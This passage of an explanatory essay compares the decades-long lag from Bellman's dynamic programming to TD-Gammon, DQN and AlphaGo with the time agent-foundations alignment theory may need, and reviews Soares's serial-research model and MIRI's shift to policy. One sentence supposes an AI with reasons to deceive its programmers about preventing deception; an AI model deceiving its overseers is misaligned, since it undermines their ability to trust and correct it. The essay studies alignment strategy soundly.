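# The decades-long lag from theory to payoff, and short AI timelines

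## The question, and the background it needs

Dynamic programming is a mathematical method for making a series of decisions when each affects the ones that follow. The American mathematician Richard Bellman developed it at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, and published it in full in *Dynamic Programming* (1957). The book applies the method to problems in economics, logistics and control. AI programs that built on the method and learned to play backgammon, Atari games and Go appeared 35 to 59 years after the book.

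Agent foundations is a younger subject. It seeks mathematical theories of how agents reason, decide, and reason about themselves, for use in aligning AI, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. The researchers hope that theory done now will guide whoever builds very powerful AI later. Bellman looks like a good precedent because his mathematics later became part of how machines learn, but that took decades. Agent foundations may have only a few years before the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who agree about the history draw quite different conclusions from it.

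### Bellman's equation

In excerpts from his autobiography selected by his colleague Stuart Dreyfus, Bellman recalls going to RAND in the summer of 1949 and asking Ed Paxson what RAND was interested in. Paxson suggested multistage decision processes. Bellman chose the name "dynamic programming" in the autumn of 1950. He then published a series of articles that, according to INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, he brought together in his 1957 book.

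A multistage problem consists of states (the situations that can occur), actions that lead from one state to another, and rewards, which are numbers attached to what happens along the way. The obvious way to find the best plan is to list every plan and add up its rewards. That fails quickly, since thirty yes-or-no decisions already allow more than a billion plans. Bellman gave each state a value instead, V(s), the most reward anyone can still collect from that state onward. The values of neighbouring states then constrain one another:

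V(s) = max over actions of [reward + γV(next state)]

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward shrinks for each step of delay. When the next state depends partly on chance, the equation uses the average of V over the possible next states.

Take a game with two states. In state A the player can take 1, which ends the game, or wait. Waiting pays nothing and leads to state B, where the player collects 2 and the game ends. Let γ be 0.9. The calculation starts at the end, where V(B) = 2. For state A, taking the money is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so V(A) = 1.8 and the player should wait. (With γ below 0.5 the answer flips, because a delayed 2 is then worth less than an immediate 1.)

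Working backwards gains little in a game this small. But if the player could be in any of a hundred states at each of the thirty decisions, it takes 30 × 100 × 2 = 6,000 small calculations like the one just done. These give the best action for every state at every decision, including states the player never expected to reach.

The method requires the player to know the rules, meaning what reward each action brings and where it leads, and to work through every state. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. For example, ten quantities with ten possible levels each make ten billion states. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still treats it as the main limit on exact dynamic programming.

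### The same values, learned from experience

Reinforcement learning means training a system by reward, so that it learns from experience which actions lead to more reward over time. One of its basic methods, temporal-difference learning, does without the rules. The learner keeps an estimate of V for each state, acts, sees what happens, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

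V(s) ← V(s) + α[reward + γV(next state) − V(s)]

Here α (alpha) is the learning rate. Suppose the learner already knows that B is worth 2 but starts with an estimate of 0 for A. With α = 0.5, waiting once moves the estimate to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0) = 0.9. A second game raises it to 1.35 and a third to 1.575, each closing half of the remaining distance to 1.8, the value calculated from the rules by dynamic programming. If the learner also started with an estimate of 0 for B, A's estimate would stay at 0 in the first game and start to rise only in the second, after the learner had collected the 2 and raised its estimate for B.

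Q-learning is a closely related method that keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state. In the example, the two estimates for A would settle at 1 for taking and 1.8 for waiting, and the learner could choose between them without knowing where either action leads. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate, but occasionally picks at random so that it keeps exploring. CyberCat Institute (2024) points out that removing the samples from Q-learning leaves Bellman's classical dynamic programming.

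Rawat similarly describes both methods as ways to solve the Bellman equation, dynamic programming from a known model and reinforcement learning from sampled experience. Dynamic programming updates every state in each sweep, while reinforcement learning updates only the state and action just tried, which takes far less computation and makes large problems approachable. However, reinforcement learning has weaker guarantees. It converges more slowly and can settle on a poor strategy with no sign that anything has gone wrong.

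The US National Science Foundation's *Reinforcement Learning* calls Bellman's method a "cornerstone" of the field. But reinforcement learning also has roots in psychologists' theories of animal learning, as Communications of the ACM's *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* recounts. Within the field, theory usually follows practice. Rawat notes that convergence proofs tend to arrive years after practitioners have shown that an algorithm works. The field's history is therefore more complicated than theory first and machines afterwards.

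### What agent foundations is

Bellman's tradition has a standard mathematical model of the problem an agent faces, the Markov decision process, which formalizes the states, actions and rewards above. But it has no agreed model of the agent itself. Q-learning is one thing an agent might do, but it does not define what an agent is. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticizes this lack of an agent model from within the field.

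The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had by then spent years on the question for the sake of safety. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the programme that gave the field its name. They held that testing alone could not justify trusting a system smarter than its makers. People would also need to know exactly what problem the system is meant to solve, and why that particular system should be expected to solve it. They argued that the first of these is a theoretical question that people can study now, although the second has to wait until someone builds the system.

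Three topics give the flavour:

- Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, where the usual models place the agent outside and connect it to the world through fixed channels.
- Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a way of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and of improving them with further thought.
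- Decision theory, as this field pursues it, asks what the best action is when others can predict or copy the decision-maker, as when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself and standard causal reasoning recommends betrayal, although the copy is bound to do the same.

AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, also links Bellman directly to this work. Hutter (2016), in *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents*, summarizes it as "Solomonoff + Bellman = Universal Artificial Intelligence". An agent can use Bellman's equation to plan in a world whose rules it knows. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction covers the case where it doesn't know them, by considering every computable world and giving simpler ones more weight. No computer could run AIXI, and AIXI is not part of the world it models. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing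 Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to state exactly the failures that people commonly blame on this separation, and prove that they occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI that also predicts its own actions. Much of agent foundations starts by examining two things Bellman could assume, that the list of states is given and that the decision-maker is not in it.

*MIRI's Approach* explains why MIRI expects such abstract work to help engineers. The essay separates problems that people could solve with unlimited computing power from problems they could not solve even then. Chess moved from the second group to the first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, and in 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but practical chess programs grew out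 of Shannon's idea. Filling the universe with as much diamond as possible is still in the second group. Nobody could program even a Jupiter-sized computer to do it, because nobody knows how to make the computer find "diamond" inside its own model of the world. MIRI wants to move such problems into the first group, and it cites Turing and Church on computation, Kolmogorov on probability and Shannon on chess as evidence that people can lay theoretical foundations "decades in advance".

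Bellman is not on that list, but he belongs there by the same reasoning, since he showed how to find optimal decisions in principle long before computers could do it for large problems. The list includes only successes, so it shows that such foresight is possible but not how often it works. It also illustrates the problem of delay, since by MIRI's own count forty-six years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion.

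How long agent foundations needs depends on what it is supposed to deliver, and its supporters have not always agreed about that. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Rice and Manheim (2022) separate four cases for the work. The most modest, "incidental utility", is that it teaches something useful about how AI systems might fail. The "deconfusion" case is that people who think more clearly about agency will have a better chance of aligning AI, even if they never finish a theory. "Precise specification" requires a theory exact enough to build at least one trustworthy agent from the ground up. "Prediction" requires a theory that can tell roughly what any agent will do, including agents built by methods nobody understands. Clearer thinking could help a piece at a time, which a theory of all agents probably could not.

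### The argument from lag

In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein felt they had to explain why anyone should start so early, when smarter-than-human AI might be decades away. The objection now runs the other way. To state it exactly takes three terms. A payoff is the first system or practice that relies on a theory and does something people value. The lag is the number of years from the theory's first full publication to its payoff. A timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. The argument is then:

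1. Theory of this kind takes L years to pay off.
2. Transformative AI arrives in T years.
3. L is greater than T.

So theory begun now comes too late.

If L is forty years and T is five, the theory will pay off too late whatever the details. If the numbers are closer, the details matter. Lag runs from publication, so a theory that nobody has written yet needs its writing time added to L. Agent foundations has a founding agenda that is already twelve years old, so part of that agenda's lag has passed. L also depends heavily on which payoff one picks. Bellman's book already treated problems in logistics, scheduling and control, and counting early uses of that sort gives a far shorter lag than counting only a Go program.

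The argument also leans on a premise it does not state, that a theory is useless unless it pays off before transformative AI arrives.

People who think theory begun now will arrive too late accept all of this. MIRI itself came to a similar view and moved away from agent foundations. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) quotes MIRI's explanation that it had grown pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

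Others accept that time is short but reject the unstated premise, holding that unfinished theory can still be worth having. The title of an April 2025 post by Vladimir Nesov states the position: *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. The post is listed on the *Agent Foundations* page of LessWrong, the forum where much of this research appears. A related reply disputes premise 2 on the grounds that nobody knows T, so theory might be a sensible bet in case T is large.

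A third group rejects premise 1, at least as a guide to the future. Every lag in the historical record comes from human researchers working at human speed. If AI systems can do decades of theoretical work in months, L could drop below even a small T. Soares and Fallenstein anticipated this possibility but were wary of it. They allowed that early smarter-than-human systems might do part of the work if people could trust the results, but they deliberately chose problems they thought nobody could safely hand to a machine. For example, an AI with reasons to deceive its programmers would be a poor choice to research how to prevent such deception.

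## The gaps from Bellman to TD-Gammon, DQN and AlphaGo

The argument from lag requires a value for L. TD-Gammon (1992) came 35 years after Bellman's 1957 book, DQN (2013) 56 years after, and AlphaGo (2016) 59 years after. It is hard to say how far each program relies on Bellman's theory, and whether the theory had useful results sooner.

### What Bellman had in print by 1957

Bellman began publishing short papers on dynamic programming in 1952, and in September 1953 he surveyed the subject in an address to the American Mathematical Society. The printed version, *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954), already contains the core of the theory, which he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision is, the decisions after it must be the best ones for the state it leads to. From this he derived his recursive equation for problems with and without chance, and for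 a game in which one player maximizes what the other minimizes. He thought the theory would be useful for "problems of the future as well as of the immediate present", and his examples include production lines, scheduling patients at a clinic, and the inventories of department stores and military establishments.

The version closest to modern reinforcement learning came out of a factory problem. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, describes a machine that makes items one at a time and can fail in several ways. Some failures stop the machine, while others stay hidden until it turns out a defective item. At each stage the operator can carry on, inspect a part or replace it. The state is a list of numbers, one for each possible source of trouble, recording how many items the machine has made since somebody last checked that source. The lowest expected cost of making N items from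 state i is then:

f_N(i) = min over decisions q of [b_i(q) + Σ_j a_ij(q) f_{N−1}(j)]

Here b_i(q) is the immediate cost of decision q, and a_ij(q) is the probability that it takes the machine from state i to state j. If we replace costs with rewards and the minimum with a maximum, this becomes the equation for V in the previous section, except that it tracks the number of remaining steps instead of discounting future rewards. Bellman also proved that in the long run the best total grows in proportion to N, at a rate that does not depend on the starting state. His proof assumes that every state has some chance of following any other.

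By 1957, then, users had an equation, a way of solving it and a theorem about the solution.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon to test whether temporal-difference learning could work on a hard problem. Backgammon has more than 10^20 positions, far too many to store a value for each in a table, so he used a neural network, a function with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. The network estimated each side's chances from a given position. The program played both sides of every game, always choosing the move that led to the position the network rated best for the player moving. The weights started out random, so the program's moves in its first games made no sense.

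*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) reports that its best network, given only the raw board as input, won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program typical of commercial software at the time. An otherwise identical network trained to copy a human expert's choices won 59.4%. Tesauro estimated that a human expert would win about 75%, so the best network was only a good intermediate player.

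The versions named TD-Gammon also received some hand-designed descriptions of the board, and they were much stronger. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) gives their results against leading players. Version 1.0 lost by 13 points over 51 games in late 1991. Version 2.0 lost by 7 points over 38 games at the 1992 World Cup of Backgammon, and version 2.1 later lost by a single point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Luck has a large effect over forty games with dice, but Kit Woolsey, one of the ten best players in the world, analysed dozens of the program's games and concluded that its positional judgment was far better than his own. Tournament players also gave up a standard opening move after TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another. The program reached expert level between 1991 and 1995, depending on how strictly one defines it, a gap of 34 to 38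 years.

TD-Gammon used the TD(λ) learning rule, which Richard Sutton had published in 1988. The parameter λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1 and sets the training target for each position. At 0 the target is the network's own estimate for the next position, and at 1 it is the final result of the game. Tesauro used 0.7, which by his formula gives 30% of the weight to the next estimate, 21% to the one after that, and so on, with the remainder going to the result. Ten moves before the end, the result has a weight of 0.7^10, or about 3%. A normal game lasts 50 to 60 moves, so for most of it the network learned almost entirely from its own later estimates.

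This is Bellman's central idea in a rougher form. Bellman's equation averages over everything that could happen next, but the program used only the dice roll that came up. Tesauro suggested averaging over all the rolls as an improvement, which would have brought the method closer to Bellman's. The learning rule also lacks the maximum in Bellman's equation, which comes in only because the program always played the move it rated highest.

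It is less clear whether TD-Gammon descends historically from Bellman. Tesauro traced the method to Sutton and to the checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959, and neither of his papers cites Bellman. Temporal-difference learning may have appeared even without dynamic programming. In that case, the 35 years would be the gap between two similar ideas rather than the time one of them took to pay off. The convergence proofs then available covered only linear networks, and Tesauro wrote that existing theory gave little indication of how TD(λ) would work in practice.

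### DQN

The London company DeepMind introduced DQN, short for deep Q-network, in December 2013. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it on seven Atari 2600 video games, using the same network design and learning settings for each. It received the screen image, the score and the list of possible actions, but no information about what the objects on the screen were.

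DQN beat earlier methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. Its average score was 168 to the human's 31 at Breakout, 470 to 368 at Enduro, and 20 to −3 at Pong. At Seaquest it scored 1,705 to the human's 28,010, and it was also far behind at Q*bert and Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues attributed these failures to the three games requiring long-term strategies.

Here the link to Bellman is explicit. Mnih and colleagues write out the Bellman equation under that name and build the training target from it:

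target = reward + γ × (highest Q among the next actions)

Q is the estimate for an action, as in Q-learning, but a neural network now computes it. Training adjusts the network's current weights to bring the estimate closer to the target, which uses the weights from an earlier round of training. The learning rule now includes Bellman's maximum, which TD-Gammon used only when choosing moves.

DQN took its type of network from image recognition. Consecutive frames of a game are too alike to learn from in order, so DQN also stored its past experience and trained on random samples of it. Long-Ji Lin had used this technique, called experience replay, in 1993. Bellman's exact calculation would have needed a separate value for every possible sequence of screens, which Mnih and colleagues call "totally impractical". They had no proof that their approximate version would converge, but it did not diverge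 in their experiments.

Of the three gaps, the 56 years to DQN is the easiest to defend as a lag of Bellman's theory, because DQN's learning rule depends on his equation. But even this gap's length depends on which achievement is counted. DeepMind's fuller account of DQN appeared in *Nature* in 2015, 58 years after Bellman's book. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the 2013 work as a major step and dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020, which would make the gap 63 years.

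### AlphaGo

AlphaGo produced the most famous of the three results. In October 2015 DeepMind's program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes this as the first time a program had beaten a professional at the full game without a handicap, which people had thought was at least a decade away. AlphaGo also won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. From 9 to 15 March 2016 it played Lee Sedol in Seoul and won 4–1. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) calls Lee the top player of the past decade.

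DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, on 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, a method called policy gradient made the copy's moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

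DeepMind then had the improved copy play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. A value network learned to predict, from the position alone, who had gone on to win. When the team trained it on many positions from the same game, it memorized the results. Its training target was always the actual outcome, +1 or −1. This is λ = 1 on Tesauro's scale, where the network's later estimates play no part in training. The value network estimated how AlphaGo's own policy would do from a position, which Silver and colleagues used to approximate the value under perfect play.

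When AlphaGo chooses a move, later positions do affect the values of earlier ones. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many lines of play from the current position. Each simulation favours moves that have done well so far, as well as moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo combines the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. It then updates every move in the line, so that a move's value is the average over all simulations that included it. Bellman's equation would take the maximum instead of the average. In standard versions of the method, the difference shrinks as the simulations concentrate on the best moves, and with unlimited simulations the values converge to the optimal ones.

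Silver and colleagues do state a recursion for perfect play. The value of a finished game is its result, and otherwise:

v\*(s) = max over moves of [−v\*(next position)]

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. The equation has the form of Bellman's without discounting or intermediate rewards, and his 1953 address contained a two-player equation of the same family. But Silver and colleagues present it as minimax, the ordinary rule for searching a game tree, and Shannon had described such a search for chess in 1950. So one could just as well measure the lag from 1950, which gives 66 years.

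The closest link to temporal-difference learning that AlphaGo's developers mention is in its search, which mixes value estimates with playouts in a way they describe as "resembling in some respects" TD(λ). *Temporal-difference search in computer Go* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2012) had already described a Go program with a closer link, which learned its values from its own later estimates, as TD-Gammon did. AlphaGo's value network instead learned from game results. So AlphaGo, the best known of the three programs, is also the weakest example of Bellman's theory being put to successful use.

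### Other starting points and other payoffs

Bellman's theory had uses long before any of these programs. His 1954 survey cites earlier work on the inventory problem, including a paper that Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak wrote in 1951, before Bellman's first papers on dynamic programming appeared, so theory and application developed together. The factory machine example of 1957 likewise came from Stuart Dreyfus's study of an industrial replacement problem, dated March of that year. These papers calculate what a firm should do but give no case of a firm that did it. They show when a usable method existed, but firms may have adopted it later.

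Another early payoff came in backgammon. Near the end of a game, when both sides are only taking their pieces off the board, each side has about 54,000 possible arrangements. A computer can work backwards through all of them and store the exact chances of finishing in one roll, two rolls and so on. This calculation is dynamic programming, though Tesauro does not call it that. He cites accounts of it from 1977 and used such tables to check his network's answers.

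At the commercial end, IBM was using TD-Gammon by 1995 to help sell its own operating system.

The lag also depends on the starting point. Programs that learn from experience rely directly on learning methods, which are much newer than Bellman's equation. For example, Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis. The table gives the lag in years for several combinations of starting and end points.

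| Payoff | From Bellman's papers of 1952 | From his book of 1957 | From the learning method used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for inventory and equipment replacement (1954–57) | 2 to 5 | none | no learning |
| Exact tables for backgammon endings (1977) | 25 | 20 | no learning |
| TD-Gammon close to the best human players (1992) | 40 | 35 | 4 (TD(λ), 1988) |
| TD-Gammon in commercial use (1995) | 43 | 38 | 7 (TD(λ), 1988) |
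| DQN on seven Atari games (2013) | 61 | 56 | 24 (Q-learning, 1989) |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol (2016) | 64 | 59 | 24 (policy gradient, 1992) |

The lag from Bellman's theory to its payoff is a few years or six decades, depending on what counts as the payoff. If it is the first valued use of the theory, the top row is the natural one to use, and the payoff came almost at once. The lag is long only if the payoff has to be a particular and much harder achievement, such as a machine that teaches itself to beat champions.

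The last column raises a different problem. About four years passed between the invention of TD(λ) and a world-class backgammon program. Someone who regards Sutton's algorithm as the theory, and Bellman's equation as distant background, will conclude from the same history that theory pays off quickly.

### What would count as AlphaGo for agent foundations?

A lag is measured between a particular theory and a particular payoff. The lag from Bellman's theory was about sixty years to AlphaGo but a few years to inventory control. Anyone who applies either figure to agent foundations has to say what the corresponding payoff would be.

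The obvious counterpart of AlphaGo is a very capable AI system whose makers can show from theory that it pursues the goal they intended. This is roughly what Rice and Manheim call "precise specification". The counterpart of inventory control would be something people who build or test AI can use now, such as a proof that a certain way of training fails under stated conditions, or a definition good enough to measure against. This is closer to their "incidental utility" and "deconfusion".

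Neither comparison fits well. Bellman's early problems were small, but solving one still helped a factory whose actual problem was that small. Much of agent foundations also studies small problems, such as an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, but an exact solution to that problem is of little use unless it carries over to real systems. The short lag may therefore have no equivalent in agent foundations, which would make it a poor precedent.

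The lag from Bellman to these game programs may underestimate how long the theory Soares and Fallenstein wanted would take to become useful. TD-Gammon and DQN used Bellman's mathematics in approximate forms that no theorem covered. This did not matter, because a game program only has to win. Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory because they did not think good test results were enough. Their theory would be useful in that way only if it held for the systems people actually build, and AlphaGo did not need Bellman's theory to do that.

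## The view that theory begun now will arrive too late

Nate Soares, MIRI's president and a co-author of its 2014 agenda, has argued that adding more researchers won't get alignment theory done in time, because some of the research has to happen one step after another.

### Soares's toy model

Soares supposes that aligning an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever a person can) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, in pieces that take one person five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks 1,800 people over ten years is more realistic, because he expects only a tenth of them to do the job correctly, and only half of the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces of serial work, whose steps must follow one another, so each piece takes 25 years however many people work on it.

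The four pieces can go on side by side, so four people can finish them in 25 years. In that time 36 others can do all the parallel work, since each of them completes five pieces and 36 × 5 = 180. Forty researchers are therefore enough, and the general rule is:

years needed = the larger of 25 and (1,000 ÷ number of researchers)

Ten researchers need 100 years, twenty need 50 and forty need 25. A thousand researchers also need 25 years, and 816 of them have no work from the first day onward.

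The serial work is only a tenth of the labour, but it determines the minimum time needed. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish the serial work, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares had in mind researchers who make AI more capable and justify it by what the work teaches them about alignment. He thinks they mostly advance the parallel work while reducing the time left for the serial work. The prospect of many more people working on alignment once dangerous AI is visibly close does not reassure him either, because they would add researcher-years and he thinks the shortage is of calendar years.

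Soares considers studies of how present AI systems behave mostly parallel, because many people can make observations at the same time. He considers work that needs the right concepts for thinking about minds serial, and compares it to general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, both of which he thinks required somebody to go away for years and rework the ideas. He also believes that fields tend to grow up around slightly wrong concepts, from which the next generation learns enough to see the problem clearly while still young enough to attack it from a new angle. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough however large the field is, and Soares considers even 25 optimistic.

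### Why he thinks researchers do not "stack"

Soares also doubts that a larger team would shorten the serial pieces themselves. In his experience, alignment researchers don't "stack", his term for when four times as many skilled people finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Each new person with a strong vision sets off in a new direction. He sees no synergy between the research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Adding other leading researchers, such as John Wentworth or Vanessa Kosoy, did not speed up the earlier ones. Good colleagues and operational support might make one such person about twice as fast. Soares says he tried several ways to get research leaders to work in the same direction and failed.

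He doesn't think anyone is doing anything wrong. There are many possible approaches, and the few people with a useful intuition about where to look rarely share it. If every approach would succeed after 30 years of study, starting a hundred of them at once would still take 30 years.

Real approaches differ in how long they take, as Soares acknowledges, so starting more of them helps somewhat. Suppose each would take between 20 and 60 years to succeed, with every length equally likely. On average, a single approach would then take 40 years, the quickest of three would take 30, and the quickest of nine would take 24, but no number of approaches would produce an answer in under 20.

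Soares's evidence here is his own experience of a small field. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a more general argument about research on AI itself. Forecasts of automated AI research usually assume that every doubling of effective researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, which the essay argues is implausible. One obstacle, described in the LessWrong version, is that experiments have serial depth, so running more of them at once helps only up to a point. This supports Soares's view that extra labour has limits. But the same limits could also slow the arrival of transformative AI, which gives theorists some hope.

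### MIRI's change of course

MIRI has acted on a similar judgement. It made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, then switched in 2017 to alignment research with much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this second programme had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) announced the result.

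Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, wrote that the alignment field was "very unlikely" to progress quickly enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI from causing human extinction. MIRI's first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards such AI, and its second was to explain the danger to a broad audience. MIRI would keep funding some research, but had become more pessimistic that alignment work "will have time to bear fruit" unless policy gave the field more time.

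Bourgon also reports a poll from the autumn of 2023, in which most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long it would be until AGI arrived, as defined by a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years. The mean was higher, at 14.6, partly because one researcher said 52. The median puts AGI in about 2032, whereas 25 years of serial work begun on the day of the poll would end in 2048.

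Shortage of time was one of MIRI's two reasons. The other was that policymakers and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously in 2023 than MIRI expected, which made a halt seem less hopeless. Bourgon still calls such policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thinks the other plans MIRI knows of are even less likely to work.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024, after Soares and Yudkowsky, its original sponsors, lost hope of results in time. According to MIRI's newsletter, *MIRI updates*, the leadership considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding before deciding to part. The researchers planned to carry on independently. In August, one of them, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet found funding.

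A reader of the newsletter asked why MIRI would campaign for a pause while dropping research that people would want to do during one. Someone from MIRI replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, although the person replying thought it good on balance that the research existed. So lateness can't be the whole reason MIRI dropped the research, because extra time alone would not remove its leaders' doubts about this line of theory.

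MIRI has since moved further in the same direction. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, its own included, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". A year later, MIRI (2025) described a communications team, a governance team, and "a small amount" of in-house alignment research. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $2.3 million on research, a category that also covers most of its governance work. Donors have supported the new strategy. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. These donations and the $3.4 million from its fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

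The people who made these decisions know agent foundations as well as anyone, and they were giving up on work they had started, so their pessimism deserves some weight. But the subject was MIRI's main focus for only about four years, which is far too short to show whether such a theory takes ten years or fifty.

### Yudkowsky's estimate

In a March 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky pointed out that more than 60 years had passed between the first work on AI and the systems of that year. He wrote that making superhuman AI safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long". Half of 60 years is 30, which is close to the 25 in Soares's model. The estimate is loose, because those 60 years include the wait for faster computers, which a theory of agents may not need.

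He used "safe" to mean only that the AI does not kill everyone. He added that people normally solve hard problems by failing and trying again, and that a failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody to try again.

For the same reason, he and Soares don't think time alone would be enough to align artificial superintelligence (ASI). *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares the problem to astronomy. Scholars agreed for many centuries that the Sun goes around the Earth, and began to give this up only after Galileo's telescope showed moons circling Jupiter. A field could likewise spend thirty years agreeing on a false theory of alignment, and learn of the mistake only when the AI acts.

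Bourgon reports in a footnote that both men have a further reason for pessimism. They believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would rather people first enhance human intelligence, for example by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

### Buying time, or working on present models

People who expect theory to be late have drawn two different conclusions. One is to delay transformative AI until the theory is ready. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) discusses governments agreeing to "hit the brakes" for a very long time, long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward. The essay *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* similarly suggests the answer may be the same as it was twelve years earlier, to pause or slow the transition to AI and use the time to work things out.

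This plan is demanding under Soares's model. If AGI is nine years away and the serial work takes 25, AGI has to be delayed by at least 16 years, and researchers have to be doing the serial work for the full 25.

The other conclusion is to rely less on theory and experiment on existing AI systems. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has been empirical, and often came from crude tricks and intuition. Its author expects alignment to go the same way, and is sceptical of Christiano's attempt to solve it with elaborate mathematics. Some people at MIRI supported a move in this direction. A dissenting footnote to its 2024 strategy argues for keeping a substantial focus on research and hiring more empirical researchers, while using MIRI's experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support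 safety standards.

This second view is hard to reconcile with Soares's model. In the model, experiments on present systems belong mostly to the 900 person-years of parallel work. If researchers complete all of that work and none of the serial work, AGI is still unaligned. Anyone who wants to replace theory with experiments therefore has to deny that the serial work is necessary.

They may be right to deny it, since TD-Gammon and DQN worked without such theory. But those programs could lose any number of games while they learned, and Yudkowsky worries about a system that allows no second attempt. The disagreement is mainly about whether lessons from weaker systems will still hold for much stronger ones, which the history of how long theories take can't settle.

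Soares would still like more people to work on agent foundations. He is more positive about it than about most alignment research because more of it is serial. But he expects it to fail, and doesn't want humanity to depend on it.

### Where the 25 years come from

Soares presents his numbers as an illustration, and only the length of the longest serial piece affects the minimum time. If the parallel work doubles to 1,800 person-years, the job needs 76 people but still takes 25 years. It also takes 25 years with one serial piece instead of four. If the serial pieces took ten years each, the minimum would be ten years, only one more than the median in MIRI's poll.

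Soares's own remarks are consistent with a shorter figure. If good support can double a leading researcher's speed, a piece of research that would take 25 years might take twelve or thirteen, unless the 25-year figure already includes that help. The model also assumes that humans do all the work. AI that did the serial steps five times as fast would cut 25 years to five.

One of Soares's examples, general relativity, also suggests that serial work can come in shorter pieces. Einstein had the first idea in 1907 and the finished equations in November 1915. This is a good example of serial work, since ten Einsteins would probably not have done it in ten months, but it took eight years. Reaching 25 years would take about three efforts of that length in a row. Soares's argument about generations is meant to explain why a field would need several rounds and why each has to wait for new people.

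### Do new ideas wait for a new generation?

Soares supports that argument by citing the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested Planck's idea in the life sciences by looking at what happens to a field after a leading scientist dies.

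They started with 12,935 eminent researchers and identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They then took the papers each of these 452 had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. For each paper, they used an algorithm to find others on the same subject, and they treated each of the 3,076 resulting sets as a small subfield. The algorithm matched papers by content, regardless of who had cited or worked with whom, so a subfield could include people who had never met the researcher who died.

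For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields around papers by stars who had not died. They matched these papers to those of the stars who had died by journal, year, number of authors, citations and the star's age. Publishing followed similar trends in both groups before the deaths, so if it then changed more in the subfields that had lost their star, the death was the likely cause.

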